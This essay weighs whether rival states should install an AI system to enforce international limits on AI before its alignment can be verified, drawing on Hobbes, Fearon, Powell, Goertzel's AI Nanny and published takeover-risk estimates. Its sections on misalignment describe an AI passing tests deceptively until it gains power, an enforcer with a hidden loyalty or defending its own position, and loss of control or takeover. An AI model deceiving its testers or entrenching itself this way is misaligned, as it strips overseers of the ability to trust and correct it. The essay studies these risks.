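# Weighing an Imperfectly Verified AI Enforcer Against Having No Enforcer

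## What is an AI enforcer, and why might states use one before it can be verified?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that states empower to detect breaches of an agreement between them and to stop or punish those breaches. No such system exists. The idea comes from a debate about what rival powers could do if AI became so dangerous that they all wanted limits on it but didn't trust each other to respect them. Within a country, courts and police enforce contracts. Countries have no such authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, and some writers on AI have suggested that a machine could one day take on that role. A modest version might monitor the world's large data centres and shut off the chips of a state that trained a forbidden model, while the boldest version would command weapons.

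Nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI system has the aims its makers intended. States might want an AI enforcer before such proof is possible, and most of the argument about the idea is over whether using one that early would be reckless or the least bad choice.

### Detecting, judging and acting

Policing an agreement means finding out what the parties are doing, deciding whether it counts as a breach, and responding if it does. Nuclear arms control divides these tasks. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to its director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which makes the formal finding. The IAEA can take some measures itself, but its Statute recognises the UN Security Council as the body with the main responsibility for peace and security.

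The Iran case shows how much can go wrong in both inspection and enforcement. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and that inspectors had had no access to key sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country. The agency could see only part of what it was judging, and any forceful response now depends on the Security Council, where five powers hold a veto.

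An AI verifier would detect and report breaches but have no power to act on them. Most technical work on AI agreements covers only detection. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use "verify" to mean detecting non-compliance. They describe ten ways to do it, from satellite images of waste heat to chips that report their own use, and leave enforcement to future work.

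Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of discovery deters a cheat only if the cheat expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé added in 1961 that if the injured state only restores the pre-treaty military balance, the cheat may end up no worse off for having tried. An effective response therefore has to go further, and the injured state has to bear the burden of it. Iklé doubted that governments would keep this up. AI could make the problem worse, because if a state gains a large enough lead by cheating, nobody may be able to punish it.

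This explains the interest in building the response into the machinery. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of agreement that would rely on special security features in AI chips. In one, the chips only supply proof of compliance and states retaliate on their own, while in the other, the chips directly enforce an international set of rules. Such chips carry out fixed rules, but an AI enforcer would also make some judgments, such as whether an unfamiliar kind of training run broke the agreement. Its aims matter once it has that discretion.

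### Why two states that want to stop may both race

States may need an enforcer because a shared wish to stop competing is often not enough. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A navy that protects one country's shipping can also raid another's coast, so the other country builds ships too, and both end up poorer and no more secure.

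Suppose two states, A and B, are each developing advanced AI, and each would most like both to stop. The figures below are invented and show how good each outcome is for A. B's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 10 | −50 |
| **A races** | 8 | 4 |

Both states race out of fear rather than greed. If A were certain that B would halt, A would halt too, because 10 is better than 8. But halting while B races would be a disaster, so A should halt only if it is more than 96 per cent confident that B will. B reasons the same way about A, and knowing that A is nervous makes B more nervous. So both race and get 4, when they could have had 10 by halting.

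Nearly all of the trouble comes from the −50. If it were 0, two-thirds confidence would be enough. Jervis likewise observes that among real states, the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly, and that countries able to survive being cheated can wait and see. He adds that leaders who sincerely want the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it, a difficulty that better intelligence would not remove.

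Some analysts think the AI race is easier to stop than this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, as a "trust dilemma" in which even limited trust would make racing irrational and enforcement mostly unnecessary. This follows if racing is also bad for the racer. If the table gave −20 for racing alone and −40 for racing together, A should halt once it is just over 25 per cent confident in B. The disagreement is therefore about what leaders believe the winner would get. A government that expects to control what it builds will need far more reassurance before halting than one that expects to lose control of it.

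### Why a better deal does not save them

The obvious remedy is to negotiate. War and arms races are expensive, so some settlement should leave both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. He found two explanations persuasive for why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it and the other knows this.

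Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without "an effective sheriff" they may not get peace. Repeated dealings usually keep people honest because a victim can retaliate, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out in detail how shifts in power produce the same problem between states. Suppose A and B share something worth 1 every year. A war would destroy a fifth of its value and give the rest to the winner for good. Today each would win with probability one half, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year to each, less than the 0.50 each would get from an even split. Now suppose A's AI programme will raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent next year. A could then get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64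 by fighting and will accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves B with 0.36. B does better to attack today for its 0.40. A would gladly promise to keep to the even split, but nothing will hold A to that promise next year.

In Powell's model, states that care enough about the future are sure to fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next and d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys one fifth, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points. A slower rise would leave room for a deal. Both states in this example know everything about each other, so a perfect verifier would change nothing. B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, and as Fearon stresses about such cases, it need not fear an attack.

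Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to an American lead in AI, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI-derived power to threaten their survival. Making sacrifices in advance to signal peaceful intentions does not work well, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would make them just as readily as a peaceful one, and would gain more from being believed. Damage to its reputation may do little to deter a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. They do think restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether such a lead is possible or what America would do with it, so the example of A and B is closer to the hardest cases than to the typical one.

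If a third-party enforcer could stop A from demanding its 0.64 next year, B would have no reason to strike now. But the enforcer must still be able to restrain A after A has become much stronger, so it has to be very powerful.

### What a machine could offer that an institution cannot

Governments appoint and pay the people who make up international bodies, and can put pressure on them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) consider it extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all the major powers would trust with enforcement, which is partly why they propose chips for the role.

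Rival states could build an AI enforcer together, with engineers from both sides watching the data and the code, so that neither side could easily slip in a preference for itself. Each could then keep an identical copy and spend months trying to make it misbehave, which no one can do to a judge. Each could also study its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the system does. They could hold the working version in joint custody, for example by splitting the cryptographic keys so that neither could alter it alone. The system would not retire or lose an election, which partly addresses Jervis's worry about successors.

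An AI enforcer might also handle secrets better than a human inspector. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives. Such a system could inspect a rival's most sensitive laboratory, report whether the rival had kept the agreement, and erase everything else it learned. The paper also warns that machine commitments can backfire badly, since they may leave no way to back down in a crisis and can be used for extortion as well as peace.

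Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) make a related proposal that requires less of the AI. In *Treaty-Following AI*, they suggest that states deploy AI agents that follow orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. These agents would restrain the state that uses them and have no authority over anyone else. The rival would still have to believe that the agents will refuse such orders.

These advantages have limits. Copying and inspection let both sides examine the same system, but having its weights is far from enough to know what it will do in a situation it has never encountered. Joint custody would also protect a bad system from tampering just as effectively as a good one.

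### Misalignment, and why passing tests does not rule it out

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its principals (here, the states that set it up) agreed on. Faulty training is one cause. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding or correcting its behaviour over many examples, not by writing in its aims line by line, so it may learn an aim that fits the examples but differs from the one they intended. For example, an enforcer rewarded for keeping the number of reported violations low might learn to prevent reports instead of violations.

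One party might also misalign the enforcer deliberately, by sabotaging it or giving it a hidden loyalty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume that states could spend billions of dollars subverting verification. A machine with the power to punish would be an even more attractive target.

Testing catches systems that misbehave openly, but a misaligned enforcer can have the same reason as an aligned one to do well on tests. If a system has aims its makers would reject, and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out, then behaving well serves those aims until it has real power. A state seeking dominance poses the same problem when it makes sacrifices to appear restrained.

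Suppose the two states put the chance that their candidate is misaligned at 20 per cent, and suppose an aligned system always passes their tests. If a misaligned system would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If a misaligned system can usually recognise a test and would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to 18 per cent, and the states have learned almost nothing, however long the testing took. They also cannot test the situation that matters most, because a system under test does not actually hold power over governments.

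A clean record alone cannot show that a system is aligned, though this does not imply that the system is probably misaligned. Other evidence is also needed, such as what researchers can learn from the system's weights. The doubt that remains after every available check is the residual uncertainty. It was not small in early 2026. Patell and Guest described making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem, and said the technology for verifying claims about AI systems was at a relatively early stage.

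### The timing problem

Powell's condition suggests that states would want an enforcer before they could verify it. Promises between rivals become unreliable when power shifts far and fast. If AI causes that shift, states would need an enforcer most when AI progress is fastest. If they had a few decades without such shifts, they could wait for verification to improve.

That is also when its alignment is hardest to establish. An enforcer has to keep up with the systems it polices, so it would probably have to be among the most advanced, which people have had the least time to study. Evidence about last year's model may not apply to its successor. Patell and Guest raise a similar worry about guarantees in general. Even if a state can vouch for one AI system, it must also vouch for the systems that this one helps to build, which they expect to be extremely hard. Wasil and colleagues report that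 many experts think adequate safeguards against misalignment may take years or decades of concerted work.

Slowing down would help on both counts, but rivals cannot trust an agreement to slow down without enforcement. Still, human inspectors and simple verifiers might sustain a modest pause for a while, and more capable AI might speed up the work of checking AI, though it would be rash to count on either happening in time.

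States could therefore have to decide whether to use an AI enforcer while they still have real doubts about it. An enforcer with a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned looks reckless compared with an incorruptible one, but it may not look reckless compared with an arms race that carries a serious chance of catastrophe every year. What should such an enforcer be judged against, and how much doubt about it is acceptable?

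## Why might a partly trusted enforcer be better than none?

Supporters of installing an AI enforcer can grant that it may turn out to be misaligned and still argue that the states would be in more danger without it. People have argued about governments in the same way for centuries, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the argument.

### Hobbes on rulers and civil war

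In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people keep their promises only when they fear punishment for breaking them, so that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He adds that where no common power can compel both sides, whoever keeps his part of a bargain first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". A state that halts its AI programme while its rival races exposes itself in the same way.

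Hobbes wants everyone to hand their strength over to one man or one assembly, which can then force all of them to keep the peace. The power to judge disputes would not be enough, because a sovereign who gives away control of the army keeps the courts "in vain", with nobody to carry out the verdicts. By that reasoning, an AI verifier would be of little use without the power to enforce.

In Hobbes's account, the subjects make their agreement with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing, so the sovereign cannot break the agreement and the subjects cannot lawfully depose it. His reason is that if a subject accused the sovereign of a breach, nobody above them both could decide who was right, and they would have to fight it out. He acknowledges the objection that people would then live at the mercy of whoever held unlimited power. He answers that the worst any government does to its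 people in general is "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) beside the miseries of civil war. Supporters of an AI enforcer need the same comparison, which John Locke later rejected.

Part of Hobbes's reasoning does not carry over to a machine. He thinks rulers gain nothing from ruining their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on the vigour of his people. A king with starving peasants, for example, has a weak army. An AI enforcer that ran its own robots and power stations would not have this reason for restraint. If it still needed people to make its chips and keep the electricity on, it would have some reason not to harm them, which is an argument for keeping it dependent on them.

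Hobbes did not think that kings needed a ruler above them. He describes them as standing in the "posture of Gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but says this does not cause the misery that lawless individuals suffer, because it protects their subjects' industry. Anyone who applies his argument to states therefore has to show that anarchy between them is, or will become, much worse than the kind he knew. Supporters of an AI enforcer think that dangerous AI will make it much worse.

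### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave the sovereign's role to a machine. He was worried about an approaching "Singularity", a point at which AI improves itself so far and so fast that nobody can foresee the outcome. He proposed building a powerful but limited AI to keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to reach the Singularity safely. He called it a nanny because its role was meant to be temporary, like that of a nanny who leaves once the children grow up.

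Goertzel describes the Nanny as somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, command a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its designers would explicitly program its goals, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

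Some of those goals are restraints. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it was misreading its instructions. Other goals are tasks, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

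He rests the case on five premises. First, halting the advance of technology is impractical. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less skill and money. Third, the same advance makes people less able to watch for such damage and step in. Fourth, building a Nanny is significantly easier than building an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

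This last premise is a value judgment, and it explains the time limit. Hobbes would have objected to the limit, because he says that people who unite under one command only for the length of a war will fight each other again once the common enemy has gone. If two states were still rivals when the Nanny's mandate ran out, they would be back where they started, or worse off, since each would have had 200 years to prepare. Goertzel suggests that people could launch the Nanny again if they were not ready. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally". So nothing in the idea guarantees that the machine will ever give up control.

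Goertzel agrees with his critics that the Nanny might misread its goals, including the goal of being open-minded about misreading them. His only answer to someone discovering a fatal flaw after the launch, when nobody could undo it, is "Oops." He finds the idea of a Nanny odious, as he does government, and says his essay is not a call to build one. But he insists that the question is whether a Nanny would be better than the alternatives, and he invites critics to name a realistic alternative that is less odious.

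### The argument for rival states

Goertzel had terrorists and runaway inventions in mind at least as much as governments. For two or more states competing over AI, the comparative argument needs these premises:

1. Without an AI enforcer, the states will go on competing, and the competition carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. An enforcer that did its job would remove most of that danger.
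3. The states can build one, and bring the chance that it is misaligned down to a moderate level, before the catastrophe happens.
4. They can put it in charge without setting off the war it is supposed to prevent.
5. A misaligned enforcer would not be so much worse than the catastrophe that even a moderate chance of one outweighs the gain.

If all five premises hold, the states can expect to lose less with the enforcer than without it. None of them requires proof that the machine is loyal, so the argument appeals to people who doubt that such proof is coming.

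### Would the competition go on, and would an enforcer end it?

Goertzel expects rivals to keep going because each would see another's restraint as an opportunity. He writes that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology next year, China and Russia would most likely see a chance to get ahead. The security dilemma could keep them racing even without that temptation.

The competition could also end without an AI enforcer, though. Human-run treaties might keep the danger low, in which case the argument fails at its first step. Or AI could speed up growth so much that one state's small lead becomes overwhelming within a few years, leaving no rivalry to police. That might be a catastrophe for the states left behind, and for humanity as a whole it could mean anything from a mild hegemony to a permanent tyranny. Supporters of an enforcer have to say which of these outcomes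 they count as a loss, and for whom, before they can claim that the loss is likely.

How much danger a working enforcer would remove depends on how much it polices. An enforcer that only limited the training of new AI systems would do nothing to prevent an ordinary war over territory. One that policed only governments would miss the few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists whom Goertzel imagines joining forces with terrorists. To remove most of the danger, an enforcer would need wide powers and a great deal of force. Hobbes says that no fixed number of men is enough to protect people, and that the right number depends on the enemy they fear. This enforcer would have to be strong enough to intimidate states that have advanced AI of their own.

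Each power that makes a loyal enforcer more useful also makes a disloyal one more dangerous. A fair comparison therefore assumes the same powers when counting the benefits as when counting the risks.

### Can anyone make it safe enough?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, raised the best-known technical objection in 2012. An AI Nanny may need the same breakthroughs as a fully benevolent superintelligence, even though it sounds less ambitious. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) summarise the criticism in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, writing that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. If that is right, building a Nanny first would gain no time, because anyone able to build it safely could build the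 superintelligence instead.

Goertzel had already answered a stronger objection in his 2011 essay, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He called this wholly implausible. A self-improving AI has to keep the same goals each time it rewrites itself, which raises philosophical and technical problems that nobody knows how to solve, and its makers cannot foresee what something vastly more intelligent than they are will do. The Nanny would be "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

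Goertzel is right that the makers of a Nanny that does not rewrite itself would avoid one hard problem, and this could make it easier to build than a benevolent superintelligence. But they would still have to give a very capable system the right aims, which is the problem that matters most here. Goertzel expected designers to write the aims in, because he thought advanced AI would come from designs with an explicit list of goals, like the ones he worked on himself. He allowed that the problem might be more serious if the designers had only a weak understanding of how their system represented things. AI has developed in this less favourable way, since developers train today's leading systems instead of writing in their aims.

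On the other hand, Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection applies more strongly to Goertzel's Nanny than to a more limited enforcer. The Nanny would need to understand human values in great detail to predict what most of humanity would oppose if it were well informed, and to work towards ending disease and poverty without doing harm. An enforcer of one treaty on AI training would need to know what the treaty forbids and how to apply it in unclear cases. That is still hard to specify, and the enforcer must also have no other goals, but there is much less to specify.

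The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replies that this reasoning applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no equals. His reply does not apply to an enforcer between rival states, which would face competitors of similar strength, at least at first. Goertzel would also give the Nanny the goal of suppressing any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its other goals. A loyal Nanny would therefore defend its position too, and outsiders could find it hard to distinguish from a disloyal one.

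#### Turchin's AI police

Another response is to use a less capable machine. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe, so someone has to prevent its creation everywhere. He thinks only AI could watch the whole world closely enough to do this. But if the watcher were a superintelligence, all the control problems would return, so he proposes an "AI police" made of narrow AI, systems that are good at particular tasks but have no general intelligence. Its strength would come from enormous amounts of surveillance data more than from intelligence.

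Turchin and colleagues rank AI enforcers on a scale of four levels. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. Above it come a large data-driven AI built by an international project, then a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and finally Goertzel's Nanny. They suggest the scale may include a "Goldilocks" path, with a system strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. They also suggest building the international system from many opaque neural modules, so that it could not easily improve itself. But inspectors would find those modules just as hard to understand, which is a drawback for wary rivals.

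The narrow design is less technically demanding, since a system that can't form long plans of its own is unlikely to plot in secret. But Turchin expects the police to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent, which would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. The advantage might last no more than a year, and he warns that the smaller it is, the more violent the takeover could be. He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic". From the rival's perspective, such a machine would be misaligned by design, since it would serve the other side. Narrow systems might also fail to keep up, because a police force without general intelligence would have to spot and stop general-purpose AI systems that were trying to evade it with help from clever people.

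#### How much assurance do the states need?

Supporters of the comparative argument reply that, whatever the enforcer's design, states can accept the agreement without being sure of the enforcer, as long as they are sure enough that the agreement is better for them than the alternative. That alternative could be, for example, a pre-emptive war or being hopelessly outgunned within months.

While states A and B are still equally strong, a war that would destroy a fifth of what they share is worth 0.40 a year to each, compared with 0.50 for an even split. If the enforcer that guarantees the split has a one-in-ten chance of failing so badly that both states lose everything, the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, which is still slightly better than fighting. If advanced weapons would make war destroy nine-tenths of the value, fighting is worth only 0.05 and the deal is still worth 0.45, so the states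 can accept a higher risk of enforcer failure when war would be more destructive.

These figures rest on the generous assumption that a state can lose no more than its share of the thing in dispute. Two governments at war over a province or a lead in AI are not usually risking the lives of all their citizens and everyone else, but a misaligned enforcer might take much more than they were fighting over. If that loss were large enough, a one-in-ten chance of failure would eliminate the advantage of the deal.

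The reply also depends on the doubt actually being moderate, and supporters expect AI to help with this. Very capable AI systems could take over much of the joint training and inspection from human engineers. Leaders may also find it easier to trust these systems. As armies and economies become more automated, a president will already depend on AI for critical work, and the same systems may negotiate the agreement and explain why it is a good one, so handing enforcement to a machine would be a smaller step than it seems today.

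Accepting an AI enforcer would be a smaller political step for a leader who already relies on AI, but I doubt that this reliance is much evidence of whether the enforcer is safe.

 

People depend on plenty of systems that later fail them, so depending on a system doesn't show that it is trustworthy. The advice would also be weak evidence that the enforcer can be trusted. If the systems advising the president came from the same kind of training as the enforcer, they could share its flaws, and a misaligned adviser might well recommend a misaligned enforcer.

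### Can the states install it before they fight?

An enforcer cannot prevent a war that breaks out over its own creation. Goertzel sees two ways to put a Nanny in charge. One party could build and impose it unilaterally, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now.

Imposing an AI enforcer would be extremely provocative. Turchin and colleagues say that if an AI built in the United States had to prevent the creation of another in China, its first job could be an act of war. Other states might launch a nuclear strike to stop anyone from completing such a machine, and merely intending to build one could attract their attention. They compare this to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's point that building a Doomsday bomb able to kill everyone could provoke an enemy even more than an attack would.

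Cooperation avoids that problem if the states can agree on terms. In principle they nearly always can, even when their aims conflict completely. Suppose two states want the same indivisible prize and each has an even chance of winning it in a war. Both would do better to toss a coin for it, because their odds would be the same and neither would suffer the destruction of a war. The enforcer would hold the loser to the result. The exception is a state that values its rival's suffering for its own sake, because it would see the destruction as partly a benefit.

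The terms of a settlement need not be fair. A state that expects to win four wars out of five will want about four-fifths of the prize, or a lottery that gives it the same odds of winning the whole prize. Such a settlement protects whoever is strong at signing, and the enforcer may then make that distribution of power permanent.

States have sometimes created an authority above themselves. The American states handed control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for common rules that courts can enforce. Neither case closely resembles this one. The American states had recently fought on the same side, and their union still broke down into civil war about seventy years later. Turchin and colleagues think that an AI Nanny may require a united world government, and that countries might give up enough sovereignty only after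 a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries.

Governments may not have time to negotiate a deal. As the stakes of the competition rise, each government has more to fear from losing, and one may find the uncertainty intolerable and attack first. Supporters of an enforcer say that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. Both effects are real, and the outcome depends on whether AI improves states' ability to reach agreements faster than it improves their ability to win outright. The comparison between an imperfect enforcer and none doesn't settle which will improve faster, but Powell's result about rapid shifts in power gives some reason for pessimism.

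Negotiating over an enforcer could even create a deadline for attack. No state will be able to strike once the machine is in place, so a government that dislikes the terms has to act before then. The best answer is to go in small steps. The states might begin with an enforcer that can shut down only a few data centres, and expand its role as they gain experience, so that no single day is decisive. This would also let them find faults while the machine is still weak. But small steps take time, during which one state may pull so far ahead that it no longer wants a deal. Of all the premises, the claim that the states can install an enforcer peacefully and in time seems to have the least support.

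### Is the worst enforcer no worse than the catastrophe?

Hobbes could rank any government above civil war because he had seen both and thought he knew roughly how bad each could be. Nobody has such experience with a misaligned AI enforcer. His ranking could well still hold if the AI favoured one side, as a corrupt official does, but it might instead be a ruler that has no use for people at all.

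The comparison also depends on what the catastrophe would be. If the race would end with somebody losing control of a superintelligence, a misaligned enforcer would be much the same disaster, so even a substantial risk of one may be worth accepting to make that outcome less likely. If the race would end in a terrible war that leaves most of humanity alive and able to rebuild, a permanent and hostile ruler could be far worse. Two people might agree on the chance of catastrophe without an enforcer and the chance that the enforcer is misaligned, but still disagree about installing it because they have different catastrophes in mind.

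### What follows if the premises hold

Suppose that all five premises are true, and that the chance of catastrophe over the next few decades is 40 per cent without an enforcer and 25 per cent with one, with the catastrophes equally bad. Installing the enforcer is then the better option. But regulators would not approve a dam with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophic failure, and the argument does not show that the same risk is acceptable here.

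It also does not show that these are the only options. If human-run treaties could bring the risk down to 15 per cent, they would be better than both. The states could also install the same enforcer after two more years of checking. Comparing an enforcer now with no enforcer ever leaves out that option, which may be the most important one for a state that is not in immediate danger. Goertzel's challenge to name a better alternative is fair, but it has to stay open for as long as people can still look for one.

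The ranking of the two options can also change because somebody makes one of them worse. A government that wants an enforcer on its own terms could speed up its weapons programme and then argue, correctly, that having no enforcer has become more dangerous. Its rivals might be right to accept those terms, but they would be doing so under coercion.

Hobbes held that consent to the lesser evil is real consent and creates a real obligation. He thought promises made out of fear are binding where there is no common power, so a man who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life has to pay it. People who reject that view can accept every premise of the comparative argument, agree that the states should install the enforcer, and still deny that those who live under it owe it obedience.

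## What would the world without an AI enforcer look like?

An AI enforcer is worth its risks only if it replaces something worse, and people who argue about it often have different alternatives in mind. Some picture a largely unrestrained race between states to build ever more capable AI. Rivals might also restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, or they might sign an agreement that human inspectors check and governments uphold. An AI enforcer should be compared with whichever of these would happen without it, and some are much more dangerous than others.

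### An open race

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build superintelligence and it had better not be a rival. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Others want to keep a lead without a crash programme. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of governments like China's because AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale.

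In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' assumptions and argue that the race is self-defeating. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must therefore be sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and big enough to overcome a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. A government that believes this about its own project should expect its rivals to believe it too.

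China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, and would have to act before America finished it. They could steal the results, which would wipe out the American lead. If security were too tight for theft, they could attack the data centres and chip factories and hope that a limited strike would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then America would have nobody to race. America might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but a race that close leaves neither side any time for safety.

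The nuclear peace depends on each side being able to hit back after a surprise attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several ways AI might remove that ability. Better sensors could reveal missile submarines in the ocean or find every mobile launcher on land, and a good enough missile defence could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. AI could also produce deceptions elaborate enough to leave commanders unsure what was happening. As in Powell's model, a state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before these systems were ready.

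Leaders could also blunder into a war that was in nobody's interest. If military technology changed every few months, they would have no comparable experience to guide them and might hold out for terms a rival would never accept.

The support for this chain of events is mostly argument. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that people who play the role readily reason this way, though players risk nothing by attacking.

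A state that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control, but they argue that if AI can give one state an overwhelming military advantage, as the racers assume, losing control becomes both more dangerous and more likely. A system able to overwhelm every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. One state could gain such an advantage only through very fast progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control each new system.

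Hendrycks and colleagues consider a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They think anyone who tried this at full speed with present safeguards would probably lose control of the AI.

They also recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than ten per cent.

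An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a government could decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and, if it holds back, a 20 per cent chance that China builds one. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead because that seems the smaller risk, even though it means taking a one-in-ten risk with everybody's lives. This reasoning holds only for someone who considers defeat comparable to extinction, and most of the people at risk may not.

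Winning would also be dangerous, because whoever commands a system stronger than foreign armies could turn it on their own country. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy its supporters hoped to defend.

The two sides may not be racing for the same thing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost a wide range of industries and are not aiming for human-level AI. If he is right, Beijing may have less to give up in a deal than Washington supposes, though its aims could change quickly if it came to believe an American breakthrough was near.

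### How dangerous would a race be?

The many published estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe measure different things. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) collect several of the older ones in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The more recent ones below come from three people who helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for slowing AI down. Ryan Greenblatt gave his in Greenblatt (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo gave his in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Hamamoto (2026) reports Eli Lifland's in *What Is AI 2040?*.

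| Who and when | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | Share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 38% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | Chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2023 and 2025 | Chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
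| Greenblatt, 2025 | Chance of an AI takeover if developers make almost no effort to prevent it | 75% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Chance of a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States races at nearly full speed from 2029 | 75% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Chance of losing control of AI under current race conditions | Over 50% |

The survey figure measures how many researchers are worried, not how likely disaster is. Bengio and Amodei's overall forecasts presumably allow for some chance that governments step in, so they are a poor guide to the outcome of an unrestrained race. The figures from Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo fit that race much better. But the three men work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers.

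Those three figures cover only AI takeover or loss of control, not a nuclear war between states that still control their AI, so the total danger of a race could be higher. The table also doesn't include a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year, which a state would need to know before deciding whether to wait another year for a better-tested enforcer.

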